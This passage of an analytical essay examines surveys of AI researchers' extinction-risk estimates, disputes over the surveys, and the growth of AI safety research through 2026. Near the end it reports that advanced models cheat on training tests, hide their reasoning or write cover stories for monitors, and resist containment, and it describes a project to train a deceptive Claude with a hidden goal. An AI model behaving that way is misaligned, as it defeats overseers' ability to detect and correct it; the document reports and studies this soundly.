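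No one can separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the replies. Hinton may have alarmed some researchers while LeCun reassured others, leaving the average unchanged. Ng's accusation against large technology companies cannot have influenced the answers, because his interview appeared after the survey closed. To measure each influence, AI Impacts would have needed to question the same people before and after they heard each argument.

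The earlier surveys show that concern was widespread before Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. In 2016, seven years before Hinton left Google, at least half the respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. He and Bengio warned publicly, and with much more urgency, about something many of their colleagues already considered possible.

Researchers were divided on what to do about extinction risk. In a 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster progress would. Only 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to what the pause letter called for. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. LeCun would agree with them, although the question did not specify whose concerns or which risks.

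AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". The 2023 answers remain the usual benchmark. The November 2026 paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 language models the extinction question and still compared their answers with those researchers gave in October 2023.

Those answers are now old, and some of the forecasts that came with them look far too slow. Respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. Three years later, Claude helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician also worked on the proof, so it does not strictly meet the survey's condition, but it came far earlier than respondents expected. People who misjudged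 the pace of progress may also have misjudged the danger, though this doesn't show whether their 5% was too low or too high.

### What worries researchers most

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about the problem Stuart Russell describes, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of those asked called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

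The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and was 70% in 2023, so most of the increase came before the warnings. The definition of safety research was broad, covering any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and half the respondents in 2023 saw examples that included reducing bias. An AI ethics researcher who considered extinction risk a distraction could therefore have said that safety research deserved higher priority.

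In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had recently posted papers on AI and analysed 4,260 replies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 written answers and gave each up to three labels. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned hype about AI, and another 4.0% mentioned alignment or control.

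The 3.4% is a narrow count because the team used separate labels for the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12%, or less if some answers carried two of the labels. The team would probably have labelled a fear that terrorists would use AI to design a virus as malicious use, which this total leaves out. Even at 12%, few researchers named the dangers that Hinton and Bengio describe as their main concern.

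Most respondents were also positive about AI as a whole, with 87% saying its benefits outweighed or equalled its risks and 9% saying the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. But both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Despite their optimism, researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, according to the team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

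These results are compatible with a median of 5%. A computer vision researcher could consistently believe that AI has a one-in-20 chance of eventually destroying humanity, probably long after she retires, that faked videos will almost certainly mislead voters at the next election, and that AI will improve medicine enormously. She would answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to the UCL team, and she would be among the 87%. AI Impacts' respondents did combine such views. About 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the ten other dangers listed.

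Her answers are harder to reconcile if she takes the 5% literally and weighs every life equally, because it then amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is hard to rank below misleading videos. She might believe that nobody can do anything useful about extinction yet, or she might use "5%" to mean only that the catastrophe is unlikely and she can't rule it out. In 2023, only 10% of AI Impacts' respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than people, so many of the others may have guessed quickly.

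O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to AI safety's interest in long-term, speculative risks. That is fair as a claim about what researchers worry about most, but the figure is weak evidence of what they believe. If every respondent had considered extinction the second most worrying thing about AI and had named only their top worry, the result would have been 0%.

### The quarrel over the questions

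Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which some researchers doubt. He argued that almost any answer based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather fund careful studies of each risk than collect guesses.

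Dietterich's objection applies to the question in which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The direct questions did not include the assumption he objected to, so a researcher who thought such machines impossible could answer 0%. The medians were still 5% or 10%, so respondents were evidently still concerned without the assumption. His complaint about guesses is stronger, since respondents did not have to explain how they reached their figures.

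Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the questions and later regretted it. He complained that they invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. A more specific question would have been easier to judge, but the answers to AI Impacts' question about loss of control suggest that it might also have produced higher figures.

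Scientific American also noted that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. The UCL team, which had public funding, also has a point of view. In their paper they criticise AI safety for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate and unequally distributed ones. Both teams published their questions, so readers can judge the wording.

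People who say 5% may mean something far smaller. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts responds that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Grace adds that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. The first point makes careless rounding an unlikely explanation, but AI researchers might still give much lower answers after seeing such examples.

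### Who answered

Response rates have become part of the argument. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their UCL survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4% and contrasts that with 15% for its own survey. The 7.6% and 4% figures measure different things.

| | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 18,459* | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
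| Finished it | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as responses or analysed | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

*Excludes 1,607 addresses that did not work.

The UCL team calculated its response rate by dividing the number of people who started the survey by the number invited. AI Impacts instead used the number whose answers it analysed, and rounded the result down. The fairest comparison is the share of invited researchers who finished, which was 14.4% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. AI Impacts' rate was probably higher in part because it paid participants. Most of the researchers invited to each survey did not respond.

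A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace's main precaution against this was a vague invitation that described the subject as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered one question, 95% finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of machines smarter than people gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not create the result, since people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote concern about it.

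Dietterich's refusal is an example of the opposite bias, in which sceptics see the questions and leave. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Of those who answered the question about an extremely bad outcome, 58% put the chance at 5% or more. If all 492 had answered zero, that share would fall to 49% and the median would slip just below 5%. This assumption surely overstates the bias. There is more uncertainty about the views of the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

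Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, as she usually does with requests for extra work from strangers. She suspected that busy senior people would be underrepresented, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were in fact only 69% as likely to respond as others. But seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so the lower response rate probably did not change the median much. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Including them might well have lowered the estimates, but it would have made the survey a weaker measure of what machine-learning researchers in general believe.

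The UCL survey has had less scrutiny. O'Donovan and colleagues invited authors of papers in four areas of computer science, including social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who use it. The team accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

### Tools and agents

Surveys that ask researchers to estimate the probability of extinction don't show why they disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop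 drives for self-preservation and control.

The clusters roughly match LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio, and respondents were split on most of the points in dispute. About 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, 37% thought future systems would be tools without goals, and 35% thought people could always turn them off. Only 27% believed that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence, and most respondents to the AAAI survey also doubted this.

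The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 were less inclined to expect machines to seek power. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance, which gives some support to LeCun. But 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is almost all that Russell's argument requires.

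Even the two camps in Field's survey overlapped. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone in this group might think the danger is real but that Hinton exaggerates it.

Field thinks some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Some 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (His abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the idea less well were more likely to say that risks were overstated and that an off switch would always work.

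This evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had no significant link with the view that researchers should be concerned. Worry may also have led people to read more about safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and a small group who were both well informed and worried could produce much of the correlation.

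Field's own experiment is a better test of whether ignorance is the main cause of scepticism. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including Russell's account of the alignment problem and a magazine article that did not mention extinction, and asked for their opinions again. Their views hardly changed, whichever text they read. If ignorance were the main cause, Russell's text should have had a visible effect, although a brief passage may be too little to change a considered opinion. The experiment was also small. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last third of the survey.

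Researchers who already know the arguments also disagree, as LeCun and Russell did in 2019. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract chains of premises from what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their views of what causes what. They rarely disagreed about present facts, and differences in values mattered less than in the debate about AI companions.

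One comparison paired LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence can bear on both questions, so disagreements like this could shrink as AI develops. But podcast guests are mostly prominent people with settled opinions, and what persuades them may not persuade the thousands of researchers who never appear on a podcast.

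### People who work on the risk

Estimates are much higher among people who choose to engage with the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% band before it began. AI Impacts had asked nearly the same question and got a median of 5%. People who expect a catastrophe have more reason to attend such an event.

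In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean was 34%, and the lowest answer was 5%. The median answer from machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was also 5%, though the 2026 question differed in having a deadline and including causes other than AI.

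This gap has two plausible explanations, and both may be true. Safety specialists may know more about the danger than people who have hardly considered it. But people also go into AI safety because they already think the danger is great, and those who come to doubt it have a reason to leave. So a poll of safety leaders cannot show that other researchers would agree with them if they studied the subject.

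The same 59 people also said where they wanted additional effort to go. About 43 wanted more done to prevent people from using AI to seize lasting power, for example in a permanent dictatorship. On average, the group leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the main danger in Hinton's and Bengio's warnings.

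## How AI research changed after 2023, and whether the replies held it back

AI researchers' estimates of the danger barely changed after Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, but their research topics changed a great deal. The number of AI safety papers at ten leading conferences grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025. But very few of those papers were about machines escaping human control, and the arrival of ChatGPT could explain much of the growth.

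### From 34 papers to 1,282

Machine-learning researchers publish most of their important work at conferences, where reviewers reject most submissions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, three language and three ethics. Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, so they first had to count the safety papers.

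| Conference year | All papers | Safety papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The growth of the conferences accounts for little of the increase in safety papers. The conferences did grow fast. ICLR, for example, accepted 198 papers in 2017 and roughly nineteen times as many in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). But if safety had kept its 2020 share of accepted papers, the ten conferences would have accepted only about 99 safety papers in 2025.

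The share of papers on safety grew faster after 2023. It tripled in the three years to 2023, then grew by a factor of 2.7 the next year and 1.6 the year after. Researchers submit papers months before a conference and start the work earlier still, so most of the work presented in 2023 began before Hinton left Google. The 2024 conferences were the first at which much of the work could have begun after the warnings.

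That timing fits equally well whether the warnings or the release of ChatGPT drew people into safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four months before the pause letter, and yearly counts cannot separate the effects of two events so close together.

### What counted as safety

Silva and Oduro had a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper and assign it to one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt. Another version of the model, given longer instructions, then judged whether ethics or safety was a main aim or a minor topic of each of the 8,374 papers in those two classes. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

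The two researchers checked the labels by running samples through a second model, Gemma 4. The models agreed on whether to include a paper in the study 98% of the time, and on whether the concern was a main aim 85% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because most papers passed that test, so two careless judges would often have agreed too. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 on that question, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then reviewed the 34 disputed papers and sided with the original label on 29.

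The count for any one year could therefore be off by a fair amount. But labelling errors would have to vary enormously from year to year to produce a 38-fold rise, and the larger set of papers from before the second check follows the same curve.

Their definition of safety covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and other catastrophes. It is broad enough to include a study that gives general insight into how neural networks reason, even if the researchers used a toy model and did not consider danger.

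In other respects the definition is strict, because it excludes most work on making ordinary systems reliable. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a wider definition for a similar set of conferences. Silva and Oduro's model classified as safety only 27% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled that way, though it matched their label on 81% of the ethics papers.

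Research on "responsible AI", a broader category, also grew much more slowly. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counted 1,278 papers on the subject at leading conferences in 2024, up 29% from 992 in 2023. The number had risen every year since 2019. Safety papers, as Silva and Oduro define them, more than tripled from 2023 to 2024, so the jump was specific to research on powerful models.

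### How much of it concerns loss of control

| Main subject | What the researchers do | Papers, 2020–25 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a network produces its output | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people want | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make a model resist misleading inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
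| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems whose work people can't easily check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | Test a model for harmful, biased or unreliable output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | Develop theory about systems that pursue goals | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming, dangerous abilities, control and biological risk | Study the catastrophes themselves and ways to contain them | 28 | 1.3% |
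| Other | | 81 | 3.7% |

Silva and Oduro point to the 28 papers on catastrophic dangers as evidence that the risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its published research. They have a point, but 28 is too low a count of work on loss of control, because each paper could have only one main subject. Scalable oversight is also close to what Hinton and Bengio worry about. Adding the papers on scalable oversight and agent foundations, 18 on monitoring and three on models deliberately trained to misbehave gives 199, which is 9% of safety papers and 0.3% of all papers in the study.

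The study also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, so it would not include, for instance, Anthropic's assessments of break-ins by its models. And some of the work on interpretability or alignment training might help to contain a rogue system even if the researchers were trying to build a better chatbot.

In 2020, more than half of the few safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025, 60% were about attacking, defending, constraining or testing them, up from 18% in 2020, an increase from about six papers to about 770. The share on agent foundations, the most theoretical work, fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other research grew while the number of these papers stayed nearly the same, at about six in 2020 and eight in 2025.

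### Whether safety has overshadowed ethics

Silva and Oduro interpret their results as showing that safety has overshadowed AI ethics. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. The gap was wider at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where 6.4% of papers were on safety and 4.2% were on ethics.

Yet the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled from 318 in 2020, and their share stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. If safety had been drawing researchers away from ethics, that share should have fallen. The figures instead show both fields growing, although a count of papers can't rule out that ethics' share would have risen without the competition.

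The content of the safety papers is better evidence for their complaint. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Some of this contrast comes from the sorting rules, which put most studies of social bias in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found three that described racial harm as a safety problem.

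They found a similar gap in the frameworks that set out when leading AI companies would add safeguards or stop. Most of these cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and loss of control. Nvidia's and Cohere's also cover discrimination. Under the others, a model could treat Black users worse without triggering any action the company had promised. This supports the distraction argument as a criticism of companies' priorities, though it doesn't show that they would have promised more about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

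### How far apart the two camps are

Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in AI safety and ethics research. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They then labelled each author by the keywords in their papers and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

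One study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. Judging from its figures for each camp, random pairing would have given about 51%, so researchers' preference for their own side looks strong.

Their method exaggerates it, however. Two co-authors always share at least one paper, and a joint paper on safety pushes both of them towards the safety label, so the method itself produces some of the similarity between co-authors. About 51% of the authors in the network had also published work containing keywords from both lists, which is evidence against two closed communities.

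Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics camps. The underlying result is about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most scientific networks are connected by a few people with many co-authors, so the finding would look much the same if there were no rift between safety and ethics researchers.

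Their measure of distance suggests a modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected this way, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

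### What the replies would have done

The critics could have limited the effect of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings in several ways:

- They could have kept doubtful researchers unconvinced.
- They could have made extinction an awkward subject for a scientific paper.
- They could have kept AI safety and AI ethics researchers apart.
- They could have lowered Hinton's and Bengio's standing among their colleagues.

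Safety research grew, but the replies could still have held it back, because it might have grown faster if nobody had objected. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the objections of LeCun, Mitchell, Ng and Gebru, but any effects they had on research should have left evidence.

Researchers' estimates of the risk stayed level after the warnings, with a median of 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of both 2022 and 2023. This is consistent with the critics having kept doubters unconvinced, but the median had also been 5% in 2016, so there is little reason to credit LeCun's tweets with keeping it there. Safety papers multiplied even though researchers on average had not become more afraid, so even if the replies kept people from worrying more, they did not necessarily hold back the research.

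Hardly any researchers publish on catastrophe, even though their median estimate of its probability is 5%. We would expect this gap between what they believe and what they write if they found the subject awkward. Some 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm at all, and the rest tend to use words such as "attacks" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards).

The difficulty of measuring scheming, rather than the replies, may have held back research on it. Conferences favour results that researchers can measure, and 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. In 2021 researchers had no model that schemed well enough to be worth measuring. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview in Transformer, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and named early signs of deception and cheating among the changes.

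To show that embarrassment played a part, someone would need to find authors who cut mentions of extinction from their drafts, or reviewers who marked papers down for them. Silva and Oduro read only published titles and abstracts, which can't reveal either. Any embarrassment also predated the replies, since the Center for AI Safety kept its May 2023 statement to one sentence partly because experts already found it hard to voice such fears.

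If the replies kept ethics and safety researchers apart, the two groups should have written fewer papers together after 2023. Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of collaborations, so their results do not show whether the gap widened. Silva and Oduro's figures are slight evidence that it narrowed. The share of ethics papers that appeared at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, so more ethics researchers attended the conferences where safety researchers present. But researchers can attend the same conference without working together, and only 63 safety papers appeared at the ethics conferences in six years.

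The separation between AI safety and AI ethics has older causes. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophers who worried about superintelligence, and AI ethics to the study of justice and of technology in society. They add that engineers often find recommendations from AI ethics too vague to build into a system. It is unclear how closer ties between the fields would have helped the warnings, since people who consider extinction a distraction are unlikely to write papers about it.

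### Hinton's and Bengio's standing

Hinton and Bengio received honours and invitations more often after the replies, which suggests that the replies did not damage their reputations. Hinton won his Nobel Prize seventeen months after leaving Google, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded it for discoveries he had made long before his warnings, so the prize shows only that the warnings did not deter the academy.

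In October 2025 Bengio became the first living scientist with more than a million citations on Google Scholar, according to Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025). Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) attributes 105,000 of them to one paper on generative adversarial networks. Citations are poor evidence of how researchers received the extinction warnings, because a researcher who finds the warnings absurd still has to cite Bengio when using his methods, and there are far more papers each year that might cite him.

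Bengio's appointments matter more here, because they concern AI risk directly. He chairs the International AI Safety Report (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. He also chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. When the panel published its first findings in July 2026, he repeated his warning, saying that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

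Governments and UN officials hand out such posts, and they may value a famous scientist even if his peers have stopped listening to him. The author list of the 2026 safety report, which Silva and Oduro cite in full, makes it less likely that Bengio's peers have. It includes Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer AI Impacts' questions because he thought they were slanted towards doom, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that institutions will slow AI's effects on society. They may not share Bengio's fears, but they were willing to put their names to a report he led.

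The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after a report on its AI panel's close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel was assessing (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). This criticism is closer to Ng's complaint about money than to LeCun's about science, and it could still weaken the panel's authority. Hinton and Bengio could also have lost some respect among colleagues in private, which prizes and appointments would not show.

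### What else made safety research grow

ChatGPT gave researchers a reason to study safety and a system to study. In 2020 few people outside large companies could experiment on a powerful language model, but by 2024 a student could try to make one misbehave. Silva and Oduro link the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the spread of chat models.

The subjects that grew are the best clue to what caused the increase. Researchers mostly took up questions that matter to any company selling a chatbot, such as how to make a model follow instructions, refuse to help with crimes and resist strangers who try to hijack it. Customers would want these things even if extinction were impossible. If fear of extinction had driven most of the increase, papers on scheming, control and engineered diseases should have multiplied fastest instead. The clue is not conclusive, since a student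 whom Hinton had frightened might still choose red-teaming because it offered a realistic chance of finishing a doctorate.

The language on OpenAI's website changed at about the same time. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on the site. "Safe" and its variants appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" and its variants never appeared more than seven times in a year. These are raw totals, so some of the rise may just mean that OpenAI published more. "Alignment" peaked at 57 uses in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT's release and before Hinton's or Bengio's warning.

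OpenAI's choice of words may also have changed how researchers described work they were already doing. A team that would once have written about "robustness" could write about "safety" instead. Silva and Oduro's model classified papers by definitions, not keywords, which limits this problem. But it used only titles and abstracts, so researchers' choice of words could still have affected the results.

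Hiring also began before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, saying that they wanted it to put safety first. By July 2023, its alignment team was working on a project, led by Evan Hubinger, to create a version of Claude that would appear helpful while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The project was direct research on loss of control, intended to test whether standard training would remove the deception.

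Jobs like these give students a reason to specialise in safety. Silva and Oduro did not sort papers by the authors' employers, so it is hard to tell how many of the 1,282 papers had company funding.

Donors who feared AI had also been paying for safety research for years. Roytburg and Miller think effective altruism has heavily influenced the field's direction, and Silva and Oduro describe a community with overlapping sources of money. But a famous scientist's warnings can also persuade people to give. Bengio's LawZero raised its 300 million Canadian dollars after he became known for his warnings.

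Research on loss of control also faced obstacles unrelated to the replies. LeCun and Mitchell had published their doubts in 2019 and 2021, and many researchers shared them. Companies keep their most capable models to themselves for months, so academics can't test the systems most likely to be dangerous. Reviewers would have wanted measurements even if nobody had replied to Hinton and Bengio. Together, these obstacles would have kept papers on loss of control scarce without the replies.

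### Fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI

During 2026, alarm spread among people who build AI models, and accounts of it point to what the models did as the cause. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that insiders issued a round of warnings in February, after evidence that new models could build complex products and improve them without help. OpenAI had just disbanded a team responsible for ensuring that advanced AI benefited everyone, so it was hardly becoming more cautious at the time.

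By August, OpenAI was delaying its Astra model, which it had found to pose potentially critical cybersecurity risks (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). A person familiar with the matter said that the attack on Hugging Face, which came before the delay, had started a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about building larger models safely (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

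The strongest report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), came out in November. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

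Her sources gave technical reasons. Recent advances had surprised even the researchers, and the models had become hard to contain in internal tests. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn the reward by cheating. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning to catch it misbehaving, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for whoever was monitoring them.

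OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. People who join Anthropic are also more likely than other engineers to have already feared AI. Even so, none of the reasons these employees gave is an argument from 2023. They became alarmed after watching their own models in tests, despite LeCun's assurance that AI was far from dangerous. The earlier warnings may have made them quicker to see a cheating model as a threat rather than a nuisance, but people can rarely say how they would have reacted if they had not heard such warnings.

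It is too early to tell from their papers whether academic researchers have responded in the same way. Silva and Oduro stopped their count at 2025 because several conferences had not yet published their 2026 proceedings. Much of the research that began after the Hugging Face attack will not reach a conference until 2027.
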